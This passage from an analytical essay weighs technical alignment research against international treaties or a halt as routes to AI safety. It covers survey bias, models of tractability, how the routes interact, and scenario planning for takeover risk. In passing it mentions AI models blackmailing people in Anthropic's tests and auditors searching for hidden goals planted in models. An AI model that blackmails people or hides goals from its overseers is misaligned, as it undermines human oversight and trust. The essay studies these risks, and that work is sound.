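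Experts may well underestimate what AI will be able to do. This doesn't show that they are too pessimistic about alignment, because these forecasts concern tasks with clear answers. Faster progress would also bring dangerous systems sooner. Nobody has a comparable series of scored forecasts about AI treaties, so we can't tell whether experts are too pessimistic about those as well.

### Who answers and what they know

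Only about 10 per cent of those invited answered the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, 14 per cent the one by Ojanen and colleagues, and 25 per cent the one by Uuk and colleagues. Such low response rates can bias the results if experts' opinions affect whether they reply. Suppose 300 of 1,000 experts think a halt is workable, and 20 per cent of them answer a survey about it, compared with 8 per cent of the other 700. The survey would get 60 replies from experts who think a halt is workable and 56 from experts who don't, a response rate of about 12 per cent. It would show a small majority in favour of a view that 70 per cent of experts reject.

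Survey results can be skewed when some groups answer more often than others, but researchers can reduce this problem. AI Impacts paid respondents, described its topic only as the future of AI progress, and compared people who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI with people who hadn't. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similar was 5 per cent, both in the whole sample and among those who had given those effects little thought, so worried researchers hadn't produced that figure by answering more often. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, people in industry made up 17 per cent of those invited but only 8 per cent of those who answered, which is a weakness in a survey about what companies can feasibly do.

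Expertise is also narrow. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 47 per cent knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. Most had not heard of more specialised ideas, such as scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't easily check). Safety researchers knew less than the other respondents about some of the harder concepts in machine learning. Hardly anyone knows both alignment and arms control, so in a survey about both routes, nearly every respondent would be judging at least one route outside their expertise.

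This may matter less than it seems for forecasts of AI progress. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. But these groups could also agree because none of them has much relevant experience.

The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than the choice of respondents. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in" some number and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Researchers can also misreport what they asked. Murphy and colleagues first reported a 23 per cent chance that AI progress by 2030 would be "rapid", but they had asked what share of the panel would describe it that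 way. They corrected the report after readers pointed this out.

### Why an unlikely outcome can be tractable

Tractability depends on how much extra effort changes the probability of success, so even a perfectly accurate estimate of that probability wouldn't measure it. Suppose that experts give a halt a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in time and alignment a 40 per cent chance, and that another $1 billion would raise these to 9 and 42 per cent. The halt would be more tractable because the money adds twice as much to its chances, even though it starts out one-eighth as likely to succeed.

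LEAP's 50 per cent forecast doesn't show how much difference campaigners could make. They may have almost no effect if governments will act only after an accident, but a large effect if a few votes in Congress will decide the matter.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. In 1963, Kennedy warned that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. His warning may have helped prevent that outcome, because fear of it built support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

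The effect can be stronger for a halt. In the trust dilemma described earlier, when a race carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, each developer does best to hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If both believe a published survey that puts this likelihood at 30 per cent, both race, whereas they both hold back if the published figure is 70 per cent. The survey's pessimism or optimism would then seem justified, even though its publication decided the result.

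Surveys in which experts rate a treaty as improbable are weaker evidence against the social route than equally pessimistic surveys about alignment are against the technical route. A government's willingness to keep an agreement depends partly on what it expects others to do, so pessimism can itself make a treaty less likely to succeed. Pessimism can also harm alignment research by driving away money and talent, but predictions don't affect whether a training method works on a given model.

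### A fairer survey

A better study would ask the same people about both routes, including what extra effort on each would change. It could recruit equal numbers of alignment researchers, specialists in arms control and regulation, and generalist forecasters with good track records. Each group would read a short briefing from the others before answering. The study would report each group's results separately, so readers could see whether people favour their own field.

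Every respondent would estimate the chance of one clearly defined disaster, such as AI causing the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity by the end of 2036, under three conditions: with current effort, with an extra $1 billion over three years for technical work, and with the same extra sum for social measures. Someone might answer 10 per cent, 9 per cent and 8.5 per cent. That person thinks the technical money would remove 10 per cent of the risk and the social money 15 per cent. Asking about a disaster instead of "solving alignment" or "getting a treaty" also holds both routes to the same standard.

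Forecasters already answer conditional questions of this kind. LEAP asked for the risk of catastrophe if AI progress is slow and if it is rapid. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted the effects of AI on AI research under several hypothetical conditions. Those conditions described what AI would be able to do, but comparing social and technical routes requires forecasts conditional on what people would spend.

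Such questions need careful wording. If a respondent hears that the US government has spent $1 billion preparing a treaty, she may raise her estimate because the spending suggests that politicians have become worried, rather than because of what the money bought. The question should say that the money comes from a donor who would have given it regardless of the politics.

A harder problem is that only one of the three futures will happen, and nobody will know for ten years how it turned out. The study would therefore need short-term questions that can be scored. A technical question might be whether, by the end of 2027, auditors will be able to find at least 90 per cent of the hidden goals that researchers plant in a new model. A social question might be whether American and Chinese inspectors will have held a joint trial of methods for checking data centres by then. Long-term forecasts from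 people who did well on 30 or 40 such questions would deserve more weight, though skill at forecasting one year ahead may not carry over to ten.

The two sides should choose these questions together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. They looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would most change their minds about the risk by 2100. Neither side moved much towards the other during the project, and answering even one of the best questions they found would close only about 5 per cent of the gap. Similar work on tractability might also leave most of the disagreement unresolved, but each side would have said in advance which results would count against its view.

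Funders could test some of the conditional forecasts directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* (2023) describes a pilot with Metaculus in which reviewers of research proposals forecast possible outcomes instead of giving a general score. Suppose a funder has 40 good proposals, half technical and half social, and money for 20. It could collect forecasts of each proposal's outcomes with and without a grant, then choose the winners by lottery. Because only chance would determine which proposals were funded, the funder could compare the two groups to see how much the grants had achieved on each route and whose forecasts had come closest. This would measure what extra effort achieves, which none of the existing surveys does, though twenty grants wouldn't show whether anyone can align superintelligence or negotiate a halt.

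## Models of returns to effort and of how the routes depend on each other

No funder seems to have run such a lottery for AI safety, so people who divide money between causes rely on simple models of what extra effort achieves. Thomas Kwa (2022) sets out the usual one in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*:

value per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

- Importance is the value gained for each per cent of the problem solved.
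- Tractability is, as before, the percentage of the problem solved for each per cent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that an extra dollar represents.

The percentages cancel when we multiply the three terms, which leaves the value gained per extra dollar.

Both routes address the same problem, so solving 1 per cent of it is worth the same whichever route does it. Suppose, using invented figures, that this is worth 100 units, that alignment research receives $1 billion a year, and that work on international limits receives $50 million a year.

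| | Technical route | Social route |
|---|---|---|
| Value of solving 1% of the problem | 100 | 100 |
| Share solved by 1% more resources | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Increase in resources from an extra $1 million | 0.1% | 2% |
| Value of the extra $1 million | 1 | 4 |

A funder who compared only tractability would choose the wrong route here. The social route is a fifth as tractable, but the extra million achieves four times as much on it because it increases that route's small budget by a much larger proportion.

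The formula leaves out opposition, which matters more on the social route because hardly anyone pays to make alignment research fail. Companies that dislike a limit, however, can pay lobbyists to fight it, so part of a campaigner's spending may only offset theirs.

### How much can tractability differ?

People who call one route "intractable" often seem to mean that it is hundreds of times less tractable than the other. Kwa argues that gaps this large are rare:

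1. Assume that returns are logarithmic, so that every doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem.
2. Take 10 per cent per doubling as the baseline.
3. A problem ten times less tractable yields 1 per cent per doubling. Solving 10 per cent of it takes ten doublings, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the resources.
4. Most problems that people can solve at all are easier than that. Kwa thought that 1,000 times the resources would give humanity much more than a 10 per cent chance of starting a Mars colony or settling the Riemann hypothesis.
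5. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would need only one doubling to solve completely, and people seldom leave such a good opportunity unused.
6. Most problems therefore lie within a factor of ten of the baseline in either direction, which is a hundredfold range.

If this is right, anyone who thinks a halt is 100 times less tractable than alignment has to put the two at opposite ends of the range. Neglectedness spans six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) on the scales that 80,000 Hours used, while Kwa thinks that tractability spans only two or three in practice.

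Some replies to the essay weaken its argument. One commenter suspected people define problems so that they are mostly unsolved but not hopeless, which would make their tractability look similar. Another thought the rule fails for very neglected fields, because a lack of spending can be a sign of a hidden obstacle. They had looked into adaptation to extreme heat and found no organisations to fund. Similarly, a donor might have a good plan for changing China's AI policy but no legal way to spend money on it.

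### Why returns might be logarithmic

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford, gave two reasons to expect logarithmic returns. One applies to a single problem of unknown difficulty. Cotton-Barratt imagines that people solve the problem completely once they have spent some amount D on it, and not at all before. If they can't guess even the order of magnitude of D, they can treat every doubling between the lowest plausible cost, x, and the highest, y, as equally likely to contain it. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is then

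log(z ÷ x) ÷ log(y ÷ x)

Suppose that aligning superintelligence could cost anything from $100 million to $1 trillion, and that the cost is equally likely to fall within each doubling in that range. The range contains about 13.3 doublings, so each doubling of spending adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion helps as much as going from $100 billion to $200 billion, for a hundredth of the extra spending.

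If researchers have already spent $10 billion without success, they have ruled out the cheaper half of the range, and the next doubling has a 15 per cent chance of solving the problem. But a long run of failures might persuade them that the upper limit of $1 trillion was too low, which would reduce that chance.

The second reason applies to a field with many different problems. Suppose that ten problems cost about $1 million each to solve, ten cost $10 million and ten cost $100 million, and that the cheap ones are worth as much on average as the expensive ones. Researchers who start with the cheapest spend $10 million on the first ten, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last ten, so each group adds about the same value but costs ten times as much as the one before. Cotton-Barratt shows that roughly the same pattern appears if they work on all the problems at once, provided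 that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. The pattern can fail to hold near the beginning or end of a field. In *Part 4* of the series, Cotton-Barratt (2015) found support for the pattern in data on drug approvals and the history of research.

He meant both models to cover politics as well as science. Lobbying for a range of related laws resembles working in a research field, while campaigning for one treaty is more like working on a single problem of unknown difficulty.

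### When the rule fails

One of Kwa's three reasons why a problem might be much less tractable than the baseline is that it might be impossible in principle. No known theorem shows that either alignment or a halt is impossible.

Researchers might also have no plan for attacking a problem. Physicists don't work on teleportation because they wouldn't know where to begin. At best, they could study a related part of physics and hope it helped. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think alignment is in a similar position. They write in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that the field lacks "even a theoretical roadmap" for solving the technical problems with confidence. If so, doubling the budget for aligning superintelligence might achieve almost nothing. Research on today's models does have plans and measurable results, so alignment is an exception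 only to the extent that those results won't carry over to much stronger systems.

Returns might also be roughly constant, as in Kwa's example of a heap of rubbish in a garden, where each extra dollar removes about as much as the last. Inspecting data centres might be like this, since a second team of inspectors can visit about as many sites as the first.

Work on a treaty may bring little return until support passes a threshold. The US Senate can approve a treaty only by a two-thirds vote, so a treaty with 60 senators in favour fails just as one with 40 does. The two largest AI powers also have to join. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a joint regime with China as the "linchpin" of one proposed slowdown.

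A threshold matters less when nobody knows where it is, as *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) explains. Suppose that campaigners will spend $100 million on a treaty in any case, and that the best guess of what it takes is $150 million. Someone who treats the guess as exact will think that another $50 million guarantees success and that $25 million is useless. If the true figure could be anywhere from $15 million to $1.5 billion, with every doubling equally likely, the extra $50 million adds

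log(150 ÷ 100) ÷ log(1,500 ÷ 15) ≈ 9 percentage points

and $25 million adds about 5. Small contributions are worth more than they seemed, and large ones much less.

This reasoning fails if people know that they are far below the threshold. A commenter on Kwa's essay pointed out that raising the budget for a COVID-19 vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would not have produced one, since distributing doses to billions of people costs far more. A treaty campaign with two employees may be in the same position, although its early work could attract the money that later makes a difference.

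A treaty restrains nobody unless it passes, and alignment has a similar threshold, because a superintelligence that is almost aligned could be as dangerous as one that isn't aligned at all. The existence of a threshold is therefore a poor reason to prefer the technical route.

Effort also can't always change an uncertain outcome. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* compares two city councils, each with about an even chance of passing a bill. In one, the members are undecided, so campaigners could sway them. In the other, most members will follow the mayor, who has already decided, though nobody outside knows which way. Alignment could be like the second council. If today's methods are good enough, or if nobody can control superintelligence, extra research changes nothing. It matters only between these extremes, in what Anthropic called the intermediate scenario.

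### Are both routes needed?

Even perfect estimates of what a dollar achieves on each route wouldn't tell a donor which to fund, because that also depends on how the routes combine. Suppose that the technical route has a 30 per cent chance of success and the social route 10 per cent, and that these chances are independent. If either is enough to prevent disaster, the chance of a good outcome is

1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 37%

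If both routes have to succeed, the overall chance of success is 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%. Suppose a donor can add 5 percentage points to one route's chance of success.

| | Chance of a good outcome now | Gain from adding 5 points to technical success | Gain from adding 5 points to social success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either route is enough | 37% | 4.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Both routes are needed | 3% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |

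If either route is enough, technical work makes a difference only if the social route fails, which is 90 per cent likely. If both are needed, technical work makes a difference only if the social route succeeds, which is 10 per cent likely, so the ranking reverses. A donor who isn't sure which case applies should prefer the social route if the chance that both are needed is above 50 per cent.

It can be better to fund the less tractable route even when the two have equal budgets. Suppose technical work has a 30% chance of success and social work a 10% chance, independently of each other, and the same sum would add 10 percentage points to the first or 5 to the second. If both routes are needed, spending the sum on technical work raises the overall chance of success by 1 point, and spending it on social work raises it by 1.5.

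Neither row describes AI exactly. A permanent halt would be enough on its own, and so would an alignment method so cheap and useful that every developer adopted it. But most advocates of a halt want a temporary one, so if alignment needs more years than a race allows, both a halt and alignment are necessary. Some disagreements about tractability are probably disagreements about whether one route would be enough on its own.

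It is also doubtful that the two routes are independent, because governments and companies that ignored the danger would neglect both alignment and limits. If the routes might fail together, each is a poorer backup for the other than the 37 per cent figure implies.

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* criticises developers' plans for having too many steps that all have to work. It counts eight conditions in Google's plan of April 2025. If each were 90 per cent likely and independent of the others, the plan would have a 43 per cent chance of working. With three independent plans that each had that chance, the chance that at least one worked would be over 80 per cent. The essay calls Barnett and Scher's report the broadest published plan because it considers four possible futures, and interprets the report as implying that a halt depends on the fewest conditions. But a single condition,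 such as agreement between the United States and China, can be less likely than eight easy ones together, and a footnote to the essay acknowledges that the joint probability is what matters.

### How each route changes the other's chances

A halt or slowdown helps alignment mainly by providing time. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, says that alignment is probably solvable with enough time but that the present course won't provide it.

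Cotton-Barratt's formula gives a rough estimate of how much a ten-year delay would help. Suppose that alignment needs between 1 and 100 more years of work at the present rate, with every doubling equally likely. Three years of work would give a 24 per cent chance of success, and a ten-year delay would raise that by 32 percentage points, to 56 per cent. A campaign that made the delay 5 points more likely would therefore add 1.6 points to the chance of success. Doubling the amount of alignment research over the three years would add 15 points if two researchers could do in one year what one does in two, but they often can't, because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Doubling the research would also probably cost far more than the campaign.

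What researchers can do with the extra time depends on whether AI development is slowed or halted. If the hardest problems appear only in more capable models, researchers can't study them directly during a halt. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project proposes slowing development rather than stopping it, under a treaty that would still advance research on aligning and controlling AI. This would give researchers more capable models to study, but it would also bring the danger closer.

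Technical work can help the social route in return, most obviously with verification. One of the research questions that Barnett and Scher consider most important is how to monitor known AI chips without exposing everything that runs on them. A commentary on the AI Futures Project's proposal, *Plan A by AI 2040*, suggests that AI systems could help enforce a deal, and that reliable lie detection would make it more stable. Its author expects such enforcement to be weak at first, when it is most needed.

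Technical work can also reduce the political work needed to get an alignment method adopted, by lowering the extra cost of using it, known as an alignment tax. If a safe model costs 1 per cent more to build than an unsafe one, most developers might choose it unprompted, but if it costs twice as much, it may take a law to make them choose it.

However, technical progress can weaken support for limits. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* acknowledges that good plans "might provide an excuse for people to call for full speed ahead", which would be disastrous if the plans failed. Suppose a research result raises the chance of technical success from 30 to 35 per cent, but the public relaxes and the chance of social success falls from 10 to 8 per cent. The overall chance of success falls from 3 to 2.8 per cent if both routes are needed, but rises from 37 to 40 per cent if either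 is enough.

Research that reveals problems can instead increase support for limits. Barnett and Scher want researchers to build harmless demonstrations of dangerous abilities and keep a database of misaligned behaviour in released models, so that decision makers can see the danger before an accident. Anthropic's blackmail tests gave developers a fault to fix and campaigners a vivid example. Nobody has measured which of these effects on support for limits is larger.

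### Which future to prepare for

The value of work on either route also depends on what governments do. Barnett and Scher compare four scenarios and rate the dangers of each, including "lock-in", in which a harmful political order, such as a worldwide dictatorship, becomes permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop dangerous AI, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
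| US National Project: the US government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: companies continue with little government interference | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage: rival states slow each other down by threatening attacks on AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgments of two people who favour a halt, and the first row describes a successful halt. If one side secretly broke the treaty, the risk of losing control would not be low.

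Barnett and Scher gave likelihoods only in words. They thought Light-Touch was likely in the short term but wouldn't last, that the US government was likely to pursue a national project, and that there wasn't yet enough political will for a halt. They also marked which research questions would help in each scenario. Knowing how much computing power frontier AI needs would help in all four. Deciding which safety research to hand over to AI systems would help in a national project or under Light-Touch. Finding ways to monitor chips would help in every scenario except Light-Touch.

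To compare two projects, a donor can multiply each project's benefit in each scenario by the scenario's probability and add up the results. Suppose a national project and Light-Touch each have a 40 per cent chance, while a halt and mutual sabotage each have a 10 per cent chance. A plan for automated safety research reduces the risk of disaster by 1 percentage point in each of the first two scenarios. Better chip monitoring reduces it by 4 points in a halt, 1 under mutual sabotage and 0.5 in a national project.

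- Safety research: 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points
- Chip monitoring: 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 points

If the chance of a halt rose to 20 per cent and the chance of Light-Touch fell to 30 per cent, the order would reverse, even though a halt would still be unlikely. The monitoring would yield 1.1 points and the research 0.7.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) uses similar reasoning to argue for preparing mainly for imperfect conditions. His five plans, A to E, are for situations with progressively less political will. Plan A has strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years, and in Plan C a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months. Plan D relies on a small team inside a company that gives it little support, and in Plan E hardly anyone makes an effort. He estimates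 the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E, yet recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D.

That recommendation suits people who can improve safety in whichever situation arises. Others can try to change the situation, and by Greenblatt's estimates this could be worth a lot even if they rarely succeed. Moving just 1 percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would reduce the risk of takeover by

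0.01 × (75 − 7) = 0.68 points

which is close to what either project achieved in the invented example. Campaigners are more likely to achieve a smaller improvement, such as from Plan D to Plan C, and would gain less from each point they moved.

Barnett and Scher try to make the social route easier by asking governments to build an "Off Switch" before they agree to use it. The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide. Governments that doubt the danger from misaligned AI could still want it as protection against terrorism. Barnett and Scher consider winning broad support from decision makers the most difficult hurdle, and therefore call work on it very important. Even perfect devices for monitoring chips would be useless for a halt if no government agreed to install them.
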